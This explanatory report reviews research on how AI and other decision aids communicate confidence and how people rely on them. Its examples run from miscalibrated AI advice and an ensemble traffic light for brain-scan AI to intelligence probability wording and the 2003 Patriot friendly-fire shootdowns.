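Every display discussed so far depends on the AI's confidence tracking its accuracy. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) tested what happens when it doesn't. People's accuracy rose about 4.7 points less with an overconfident AI than with a well-calibrated one. Relying on the AI when it was wrong (misuse) lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, but other effects partly offset this loss. An underconfident AI led to a similar loss because people rejected advice they should have taken (disuse).

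Miscalibration is also hard to notice from experience. Suppose an AI is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence. It still has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine of the first ten such answers right, so a new user could easily conclude that the stated figure is accurate. If a user sees only a green light, several failures could mean that the AI is overconfident or that the designer accepted a high failure rate.

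A 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues seems to point the other way. People in it made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been, according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025). The two findings are compatible because exaggerated confidence makes people follow an AI more. This helps if the AI is usually right and people would otherwise ignore it, but hurts when the AI is wrong and they would otherwise have noticed.

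Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibrating a model's probabilities changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 online workers saw predictions of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration reduced the average error in the model's probabilities from nearly 9 percentage points to less than 1, but this alone did not make people's decisions track the predictions more closely. Their decisions tracked the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the numbers for the way people perceive probabilities.

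The adjustment uses prospect theory, a model of choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this model, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is a number that researchers estimate from people's choices. With the value of 0.71 that Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, people respond to 90% as if it were 79%, and to 10% as if it were 17%. The adjusted display therefore shows more extreme numbers. If the true chance of rain is 79%, it shows about 90%.

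This made decisions and predictions agree more closely, but it isn't clear that the decisions were better, because nobody had specified how much would be lost if an activity was cancelled or rained out. The method also displays a false number, which would mislead a user who applied the cost-loss rule to it or kept a record of how often it rained. Participants' stated trust did not depend on which version they saw, so asking users whether they trust a display is a poor way to find out whether its numbers are right.

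### Choosing among ten AI systems

People who buy or select AI products need system-level signals. The experiment closest to a dashboard of such signals is *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), by Erlei, Cau and colleagues from the universities of Göttingen, Cagliari and Delft, among others. They had 330 people make 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. Each time, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and each correct answer earned ten pence.

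Some of the systems were what economists call lemons, products with hidden defects. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons about 15%, although the paper's descriptions of the lemons' accuracy vary. Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others also saw an accuracy label of roughly 65% or 90%. All the good systems and a third of the lemons had the higher label. A real product might also have a misleadingly high label if it did well on a benchmark and badly elsewhere.

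| Lemons in the market | Share of delegated decisions that went to lemons, names only | Same, with accuracy labels | Lemons among systems labelled 90% | Actual accuracy of systems labelled 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 32% | 6% | 1 in 8 | 81% |
| 6 of 10 | 57% | 35% | 1 in 3 | 65% |
| 9 of 10 | 92% | 85% | 3 in 4 | 34% |

The last two columns follow from the design. The same 90% label corresponded to an accuracy of 81% in the best market and 34% in the worst, where participants would have done better on their own. This is the base-rate problem from the medical examples. A buyer can't interpret a quality mark without some idea of how many bad products also carry it.

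Labels helped when lemons were less common. They added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions in the best market and 0.8 in the middle one, but had no clear effect in the worst. Real labels may help less, because the lemons in the experiment were wrong 85% of the time, which is much worse than most products on sale.

The labels helped people choose between AI systems but did not change how often they used one. In the worst market, people with labels should have stopped delegating, but many continued. Participants were not told how common lemons were and learned little about this from experience. They overestimated the number when it was low and underestimated it when it was high.

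A further 30 people in the worst market saw a second label, for the quality of the data behind each system, which identified the one good system every time. They rarely chose a bad system, but even so they delegated only 58% of their decisions. Most should have delegated everything, since the good system was right 90% of the time and the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. By delegating less, they each got about five fewer answers right on average. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence and a wish to stay in control may explain this.

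### Managers and clinicians

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested AI dashboards on the people who would use them at work. In one of the most relevant, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their deputies, to use an AI forecast of how many nurses a ward would need. The screen flagged days when the planner had to act because there were too many or too few staff. Some versions also showed the forecast's uncertainty as a shaded band around it.

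Staff read the flags almost perfectly. When asked which days needed action, they averaged about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly named ones. When asked which days had the most or least uncertain forecasts, they averaged between 0.28 and 0.50. Many picked the day when the band was highest instead of widest, even after reading a note that explained the band, and one asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?"

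The band also lowered confidence in decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. People should be less confident about a forecast that could easily be wrong, so this drop may not be a cost, as Rollwagen and colleagues treat it. Confidence had no clear relationship with how well people answered the questions, so the study can't show whether the drop was appropriate.

The researchers recommend colour categories, warnings when uncertainty passes a threshold, and advice on what to do, such as planning for spare staff, but they did not test these ideas. A hospital could also build the uncertainty into the flag by flagging any day when the chance of having too few nurses exceeds the ward's action threshold. Planners would then get the kind of signal they read well, although somebody would have to decide what chance of understaffing is acceptable on each ward.

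The AI also suggested six changes to the rota, and staff accepted about four and a half on average whether or not it gave reasons. But eye tracking showed that staff spent a smaller share of their time looking at the rota when reasons were on the screen. They may have taken the presence of a reason as reassurance instead of checking the suggestion.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an interface for AI risk estimates with 16 clinicians. Average mental workload fell by about 6 points out of 100 for both juniors and seniors, although the paper reports that the interface reduced it particularly for juniors. Only the juniors' result was statistically significant. A lighter workload could come from relying on the AI too much as easily as from using it well.

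Red alerts alone may do little to change what clinicians do in routine care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, introduced an AI that reviews clinicians' decisions and raises red alerts about possible errors. Managers tracked how often clinicians left an alert in red. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left them in red only slightly less often than those for whom the AI ran silently, even though Penda judged the alerts to be generally good. Managers then coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues', and many were surprised by their ranking. Such rankings encourage clinicians to act on good alerts, but they also reward clearing alerts that are wrong, so a fall in the share of alerts left in red doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians are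 relying on the AI more appropriately.

There is even less evidence about executives. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) proposes a theory of how executives make decisions with AI. It draws on research with clinicians, including a 2021 experiment in which physicians with different levels of expertise were susceptible to wrong advice about chest X-rays. The paper acknowledges that none of the clinical studies it discusses validates the theory for executives, who often have to decide whether an organisation should use a system rather than whether one of its answers is right.

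## A traffic light for an AI that reads brain scans

Hospitals often use commercial AI products whose confidence they cannot see. A product that checks CT scans for bleeding in the brain may tell the radiologist only whether it found a bleed, and the hospital can't get a probability from it because the manufacturer keeps the model's workings secret. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe a workaround in which five other models analyze the same scan. The output-level signal is a green, yellow or red light that shows the radiologist how far those models agree with the product.

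The Stanford University researchers call the system an ensembled monitoring model. They tested it on an FDA-cleared product and an open-source model, with similar results. The figures below are for the FDA-cleared product.

### Five models and a vote

The five models are neural networks of different designs, all trained on the same public collection of 18,370 head scans. For each new scan, every model estimates the probability of a bleed and turns it into a yes or no. The colour depends on how many models give the same answer as the product.

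| Models that agree with the product | Product reports a bleed | Product reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Green | Green |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1 or 2 of 5 | Red | Yellow |
| 0 of 5 | Red | Red |

Green means increased confidence, yellow similar confidence and red decreased confidence, relative to the product's usual accuracy for that kind of answer. The researchers set the cut-offs with advice from radiologists, after seeing how accurate the product was at each level of agreement.

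The paper suggests that when the light is red, the radiologist set aside the AI's answer and read the scan as usual. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), suggests proceeding on green, taking a closer look on yellow and seeking a second opinion on red. A second opinion takes up a colleague's time, so under the cost-loss rule the chance of error must be higher to justify it than to justify a closer look.

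The cut-offs are most lenient where a mistake is most dangerous. If the product reports no bleed but four of the five models detect one, the light is only yellow. A stricter rule would turn many correct answers red, because most "no bleed" answers are right. But a missed bleed can kill, and the cut-offs don't reflect how much worse that is than a false alarm.

### Green lights on wrong answers

The test used 2,919 scans, of which 1,315 showed bleeding. The product missed 532 of those bleeds, or 40%.

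| Product's answer and the vote | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed, all five agree | 632 | 21 | 3% |
| Bleed, at least one disagrees | 151 | 39 | 21% |
| No bleed, all five agree | 847 | 117 | 12% |
| No bleed, at least one disagrees | 697 | 415 | 37% |

All five models agreed with a correct answer in 1,479 cases and with a wrong one in 138, so about 8.5% of green lights were on wrong answers. Fang and colleagues report 4% because they divide by all the scans, but a radiologist looking at a green light needs to know how often green lights are wrong. Most of the 138 errors were missed bleeds, and a green light beside "no bleed" was wrong 12% of the time. Bleeding was far more common in this test set (45% of scans) than among the hospital's outpatients (9%), so the product would have fewer bleeds to miss in outpatients.

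Most of the wrong answers behind green lights were on scans with extremely subtle bleeds, or with something that looked like blood, such as a calcium deposit or a tumour. The models all get these scans wrong together. All five missed 22% of the bleeds that the product had missed, and the paper's accuracy figures imply that all five spotted about 19%. If each model had an even chance of spotting such a bleed and they made their mistakes independently, both figures would be about 3%. No set of independent models could produce both 22% and 19%, however accurate each one was. Agreement among these five models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent ones.

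Their shared training data may be part of the reason. Fang and colleagues don't know whether the manufacturer used the same public scans. They suggest training the monitoring models on artificial examples of difficult cases. This might help with errors caused by a lack of such examples, but less with bleeds that barely show on the scan.

Radiologists may not catch these errors either. The policy brief says the scans on which the monitoring system fails are similarly hard for people, and a green light could make people look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 experiment in which ten readers examined breast X-rays, first alone and six weeks later with an AI that marked suspicious areas. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they looked at those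 images slightly less closely. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in practice, and it displayed no confidence colours. Still, the result suggests that false reassurance from an AI can make readers miss many cancers they would have found alone.

### Corrected errors and false alarms at three base rates

In the Stanford study, Fang and colleagues calculated how much the traffic light would improve accuracy, assuming that radiologists would review every red case and always reach the right answer. No radiologist actually used it. They resampled the scans to give base rates of 30%, 15% and 5%. A false alarm here is a red light on a correct answer from the AI.

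At a base rate of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 patients have a bleed. The product reports a bleed in about 65 patients and is right about 30 of them, or 46%. The light turns red for 11 of the wrong reports and one of the right ones. Correcting the 11 raises accuracy among these 65 reports to about 63%, a relative increase of 38%. Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, reports this as an increase in accuracy of "up to 38.57%", which readers could easily mistake for a gain of 38 percentage points across all scans.

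The paper's percentages imply these counts at each base rate.

| Per 1,000 scans | "Bleed": errors corrected | "Bleed": false alarms | "No bleed": errors corrected | "No bleed": false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| Base rate 15% | 10 | 4–5 | 11 | 13 |
| Base rate 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

As bleeds become rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the product's errors and missed bleeds a smaller share. A red light therefore becomes more useful on a "bleed" result and less useful on a "no bleed" result.

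Fang and colleagues conclude that the benefit outweighs the false alarms at all three base rates when the product reports a bleed, but only at 30% when it reports none. To reach this conclusion, they compare the relative gain in accuracy for one kind of answer with false alarms as a share of all scans, so the two percentages have different denominators. The number of corrected errors is about equal to the number of false alarms for "bleed" at 30% and for "no bleed" at 15%.

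Comparing counts still gives a missed bleed the same weight as an unnecessary review. At a 5% base rate, about 18 "no bleed" answers in 1,000 scans get a red light, and four of those 18 are missed bleeds. By the cost-loss rule, a review is worthwhile if its burden is less than about a fifth of the harm it could prevent. A few extra minutes with a scan is surely a smaller burden than that, so radiologists should probably act on these red lights even where the paper's comparison is unfavourable. The case for doing so is weaker if frequent false alarms lead them to ignore the light, or if a red light means calling in a colleague.

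The chance that an answer is wrong also varies widely within each colour. The estimates below combine the study's counts with its reported gains and false alarms.

| Chance that the answer is wrong | "Bleed": green | "Bleed": yellow | "Bleed": red | "No bleed": green | "No bleed": yellow | "No bleed": red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 30% | 6% | 25% | 48% | 7% | 20% | 68% |
| Base rate 15% | 13% | 45% | 69% | 3% | 9% | 47% |
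| Base rate 5% | 34% | 74% | 88% | 1% | 3% | 21% |

A yellow "no bleed" in a clinic with a 30% base rate is about as likely to be wrong as a red one in a clinic with a 5% base rate. If the second clinic is right to review its red cases, the first should review its yellow ones too. It would find many more bleeds, because roughly 315 of the product's 532 missed bleeds were yellow and about 100 were red. If both clinics used the same cut-offs, the same colour would require different actions in each.

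Colours can also mislead within a single clinic. At a 5% base rate, a green "bleed" is wrong about a third of the time, while a red "no bleed" is wrong only about a fifth of the time. The first figure is very uncertain because it depends on 21 scans. But such reversals can happen because green means only that an answer is more reliable than the product's usual answers of the same type.

A hospital would also have to know its base rates of bleeds. The paper's results section links 30% to emergency patients, 15% to inpatients and 5% to outpatients, and Carey repeats the first and last figures. But the methods section lists the rates measured at the study's hospital as 6.5% for emergency patients, 35% for inpatients and 9% for outpatients. At 6.5%, only about a quarter of red "no bleed" lights would mark a real error, compared with two thirds at 30%.

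All these corrections are to the AI's answers, and they help patients only when the radiologist would otherwise have made the same mistake. Radiologists find most bleeds without help.

### A 60% confidence cut-off in Würzburg

Hospitals wouldn't need outside models if manufacturers supplied a usable confidence score. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Siemens prototype that supplies one, using 2,960 head scans from a German university hospital. The score runs from 50% (low confidence) to 100%. The researchers treated every scan scoring below 60% as suspicious, so a radiologist would review it even if the AI had found nothing.

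This rule sent an extra 73 scans to review, or 2.46% of the total. Missed bleeds fell to 16 from 19 or 20 (the paper gives both figures), so radiologists would review roughly 20 extra scans for each extra bleed found. The Stanford system's red lights would find far more bleeds per review at a similar base rate, mainly because the Siemens prototype had already caught 94% of bleeds and left few to find. Most of the bleeds the prototype missed had scores of at least 60%, so this cut-off also left confident errors in place.

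The study probably overstates how well the rule works, because Tombach and colleagues chose the 60% cut-off after trying ten on the same scans they used to measure its effect. They also took the original radiology report as correct unless the AI disagreed with it, so a bleed that both the radiologist and the AI had missed would count as a correct answer. The original reports had identified 95% of the known bleeds. The researchers did not test the cut-off in daily work, where it might be most useful as a safeguard if a hospital used the AI to decide which scans to read first.

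### Radiologists who saw a signal

Neither Stanford publication reports that the traffic light has been used in a clinic. Stanford Medicine's *Stanford Radiology AI Development and Evaluation Lab Announces Strategic Partnership* describes plans to develop AI monitoring with Radiology Partners, a large American practice, but does not mention a trial of the light. The lab has also developed a method that compares each new scan with past scans on which a product had correctly reported no bleed. Carey reports in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* that this method could raise a commercial AI's sensitivity from 64% to 75% or 81%, depending on the threshold, with moderate increases in false positives. A hospital could use such a method to set its own balance between missed bleeds and extra work.

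The closest test with radiologists comes from breast screening. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a conference study of a three-zone signal: the AI's positive answer is reliable, its negative answer is reliable, or the radiologist should rely on their own assessment. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this signal, 73% with standard AI and 62% without AI, although the article's summary gives the first figure as 93%.

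These large gains may not carry over to ordinary screening. When readers worked without AI, a third of the mammograms they cleared showed cancer, so cancer must have been far more common in the test set than in ordinary screening. The study also found no significant difference in specificity or overall discrimination. Some of the gain may therefore have come from readers being more willing to recall women for further tests, with a loss of specificity too small for the study to detect. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, wants larger reader studies.

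There is much more evidence on a related signal in everyday use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened in Germany. An AI tagged the mammograms it considered clearly normal, gave no tag when it was unsure, and raised an alert if a radiologist cleared a mammogram it considered highly suspicious. Its developers had used past data to set thresholds that would tag about 60% of mammograms as normal and trigger the alert rule for 1.5%. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal, 30 seconds on one with no tag and 99 seconds on one that met the alert rule.

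After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Among women whose mammograms the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the other group. At the other group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. Some radiologists may have overlooked cancers because of the reassuring tag, but the difference is barely larger than chance would explain, and radiologists chose when to use the AI, sometimes after seeing the tag. Even if false reassurance caused the whole gap, the alerts would still have led to many more diagnoses than the tags prevented.

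In a Dutch study, researchers considered letting an AI decide alone whenever it was confident. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that they set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past mammograms and tested them on the other half, which avoids a weakness of the Würzburg study. The AI was certain about 38% of cases, and letting it read those alone would have left cancer detection and recall rates almost unchanged. It would have missed one cancer that radiologists had found at screening, in a 52-year-old woman, and because it rated its answer as certain, no radiologist would have looked at her mammogram.

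## Intelligence estimates and combat identification: signals for officials and commanders

An intelligence agency gives an official a phrase, such as "likely" or "moderate confidence", where the Stanford system shows a radiologist a colour. Human analysts choose the phrase without any AI, to describe a risk in the world. But like a traffic light, it reduces a probability to a broad category, and researchers have measured the loss on a very large set of forecasts.

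Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this expected readers to take it as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues use the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to introduce their study of what is lost through such vagueness.

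### Rounding off 888,328 forecasts

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave numerical probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. The study covers 1,832 people and 380 yes/no questions.

Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

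They then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its category and scored it again, using two, three or seven categories. The two-category version represents phrases like "we judge", which indicate only that a claim is probably true. The three-category version represents low, moderate and high confidence. The seven-category versions match the lists of terms that US agencies use, either with equal ranges or with the 2015 official ranges, which are narrower at the ends of the scale. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score across questions, with the median in brackets.

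| Rounded to | Everyone | Untrained, working alone | Trained, working in groups | Superforecasters (top 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rounded (average score) | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Seven official ranges | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three categories | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
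| Two categories | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Better forecasters lost more accuracy, because rounding does harm only where it removes accurate distinctions. The 562% must be an average of each question's own percentage change, dominated by questions on which the superforecasters were almost perfect. It cannot be an increase on 0.093, because with two categories every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, so no score can be worse than 0.5625, and a 562% increase would exceed that. The median is a better guide, and by that measure their scores still more than doubled.

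The losses grow so fast because the penalty for rounding is the square of the rounding error. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is r, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − r)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for rounding. For an event with a 2% chance, the unavoidable part is about 0.020. Rounding to 25% adds 0.053, rounding to 7% (the lowest of seven equal ranges) adds 0.003, and rounding to 3% (the lowest official range) adds almost nothing. The official ranges and the equal ones both have seven categories, so the superforecasters' much smaller loss with the official ones comes from where the boundaries lie.

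Rounding forecasts near 0 and 100% hurt some forecasters and helped others. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' most extreme forecasts to the seven equal ranges, scores became 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding made scores 3.4% worse on average but 0.5% better at the median. Under another scoring rule, which penalizes misplaced certainty more severely, rounding improved both the average and the median for forecasters as a whole. Nearly a fifth of all forecasts were exactly 0 or 100%, and many of the people who made them would have scored better with less certain forecasts. Around the middle of the scale, rounding made everyone's scores less than 2% worse.

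The official vocabulary does consistently sacrifice accuracy, as the study concludes, but the typical loss is only about 1%, and the case against using two or three categories is much stronger than the case against seven. The forecasters were volunteers who made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results may not hold for questions about the next decade. Once the researchers had allowed for overall accuracy, precision did not seem to depend on education or skill with numbers. Working in a team and an hour of training each increased the number of categories people could use reliably.

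The Brier score also treats all users alike, because it is proportional to their average avoidable loss if their action thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A real official has one threshold for each decision and may lose nothing from rounding, like user A with the 20% light. Rounding might not have hurt Kennedy either. If he wanted better than even odds, a two-category estimate that the invasion would probably fail would have told him enough. The phrase he got failed because nobody had agreed what range of probabilities it covered.

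### Probability and confidence

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) distinguish the probability that a judgement is true from analysts' confidence in reaching it, which concerns second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about the probability itself. An analyst can be very sure that a probability is 50%, as most people are about a fair coin landing heads. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence in this sense.

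Official reports can blur the difference between how likely a conclusion is and how good the evidence for it is. The US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included a guide to 14 terms for probability, but Friedman and colleagues found none of them in its key judgements. The assessment instead stated some conclusions with "high confidence". The CIA and FBI had high confidence that President Putin had aimed to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. A reader could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely this was or about how good the evidence was. An official would want to know the likelihood when deciding whether to act now, and would also want to know the quality of the evidence when deciding whether to collect more intelligence.

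### Officials who see numbers and officials who give them

Many intelligence professionals oppose numerical probabilities because they fear that a number will make a guess look scientific. Leaders might then act too readily, or stop looking for more evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested these concerns in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online.

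The experiments undermine the fear that numbers cause a rush to act. Decision-makers who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who saw words, and more open to gathering further information. People who favour a plan may read a vague phrase as encouragement, as Kennedy apparently did. Less support for action isn't always an improvement, though, since some risky plans are worth attempting.

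In the same experiments, using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially those who were least accurate. Numerical estimates may therefore help readers while harming the judgement of the analysts who write them.

A much larger study suggests that the second effect may be small. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Their biases were similar whether they used numbers or words. The biases were also severe, as statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time.

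Coarsening would help people this overconfident. By the formula above, a forecast of 90% for claims that are true 58% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.346. Treating the forecast as 75%, the midpoint of the upper of two categories, lowers the score to 0.273. Correcting it to 58% would lower the score to 0.244 without making well-calibrated colleagues' forecasts less precise. Friedman found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence, which sacrifices much less than removing detail from everyone's forecasts.

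Officials gave these answers in a survey, without the research and review that go into a real intelligence report. Friedman cites an earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Moving their forecasts closer to 50 percent would have made them less accurate. An agency therefore has to check its analysts' past forecasts to know whether vaguer language would correct their errors or add to them.

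### Words, shades of grey and thick lines

Some organisations prefer to show uncertainty visually. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets three charts of people who might belong to an insurgent group. A line connected each person to the group, and its label, darkness or thickness showed how likely membership was. The participants estimated each probability as a percentage.

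| Measure | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who read the scale in the usual direction | 98% | 81% | 93% |
| Sensitivity to the intended probability (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest estimates of the same signal (percentage points) | 64 | 56 | 53 |
| Same estimate when the signal appeared again | 84% | 63% | 54% |

Words did better than thickness on sensitivity and consistency, but the differences between words and darkness on those measures could be due to chance. Readers interpreted the probability differently from one another in every format.

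The sensitivity figures overstate how well the pictures worked. Nobody had told participants whether a darker line meant a higher or lower chance, so the researchers gave full credit for either reading. About a fifth of participants took darker lines to mean less likely, and an officer who did this in the field would suspect the wrong people. A key beside the chart would presumably prevent most such mistakes. The experiment had no group that saw numbers, so it can't show whether either format is a good substitute for a percentage.

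People misread even official terms. British guidelines use "remote chance" for probabilities of up to 5%, but the median participant read it as 30%. The median reading of "realistic possibility", which has an official midpoint of 45%, was 60%. The participants were not native English speakers, which may have contributed, but allied forces routinely share intelligence in English. If an analyst means 2.5% and the reader understands 30%, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.076, more than the penalty for rounding 2.5% to 25%. The study of rounded forecasts assumes that readers take each word at its official midpoint, so it probably understates how much accuracy is lost when analysts use words instead of numbers.

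### Labels for friends and unknowns

A soldier deciding whether to shoot needs a much faster signal than an intelligence report. An identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system sends a coded query to a vehicle, aircraft or person, and a working transponder answers automatically. An answer means "friend", but silence means only "unknown", because an enemy, a civilian and a friend with a broken transponder all fail to answer.

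The chance that someone marked "unknown" is a friend depends on the mix of friends and enemies nearby. Suppose transponders work 90% of the time and a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies. The device marks 55 people as unknown, and five of them (9%) are friends. With 90 friends and ten enemies, it marks 19 as unknown, and nine of them (47%) are friends. A soldier who has learned in the first setting to treat "unknown" as "enemy" would kill many friends in the second, even though the equipment and its label are the same.

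Telling people how reliable a combat identification aid is seems to help. In a simulated combat task, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) varied the aid's reliability and told half of their 24 participants how reliable it was. Those who knew adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then showed the reliability on the display. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol combined the target's identity with the aid's reliability than when the display showed them separately.

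*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found something similar in a simulated search for underwater mines. The researchers changed the aid's false-alarm rate partway through, but not its overall ability to tell mines from other objects. People who knew about the change trusted the aid more, and their own readiness to report a mine stayed about the same. Among those who did not know, that readiness seemed to shift in the same direction as the aid's.

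In these experiments, people learned how reliable the aid was in general, which is a system-level signal. It helps people decide how much other evidence they need, though it doesn't show which of the aid's labels are wrong. It is easy to provide if someone has tested the aid in conditions like those it is used in.

Few studies have used soldiers with real weapons. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes live-fire scenarios in which 12 military police wore darkened goggles and used an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both visibility and reliability mattered, as the researcher expected. A soldier who can barely see the target has little to check the aid's label against, so the aid's errors matter most when visibility is poor, which is also when soldiers most want its help.

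People may follow a machine's advice even when it is random, if they have no information about its reliability. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations in which participants identified targets as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's randomly chosen opinion. Their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were more willing to reverse a judgement that a target was an enemy than a judgement that it was a civilian, so bad advice was more likely to dissuade them from attacking than to persuade them to attack. They also changed their answers more readily when the first had been wrong, which limited the loss of accuracy.

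### Two friendly aircraft that Patriot crews shot down

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system's computer classified aircraft and missiles using fixed rules rather than machine learning. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

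The symbol signalled an incoming threat, but the British summary mentions nothing on the screen that showed how likely the classification was to be right. The Tornado's flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile only because it had begun to descend, and the British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. A display that marked the classification as doubtful might have persuaded them to wait a few more seconds, though waiting would have put their own lives at risk if the missile had been real.

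The label was only one link in a long chain. The inquiry found eight contributory factors, and the table lists the main ones.

| Part of the chain | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, instead of the known threat from Iraq |
| The Tornado's transponder | It had a fault, most likely a loss of power, which the cockpit did not display |
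| The battery's IFF equipment | It lacked the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used |
| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture |
| Training | It taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms |
| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |

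The transponder fault also involved a misleading signal in the Tornado's cockpit. The crew had procedures for flying without IFF but no reason to use them, because certain power failures triggered no warning, so a failed transponder looked the same as a working one. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

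The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the transponder's failure, found no negligence, and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied but considered the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

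The second shooting shows how labels can reinforce each other. On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery in Iraq mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports left operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered two missiles to be launched, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

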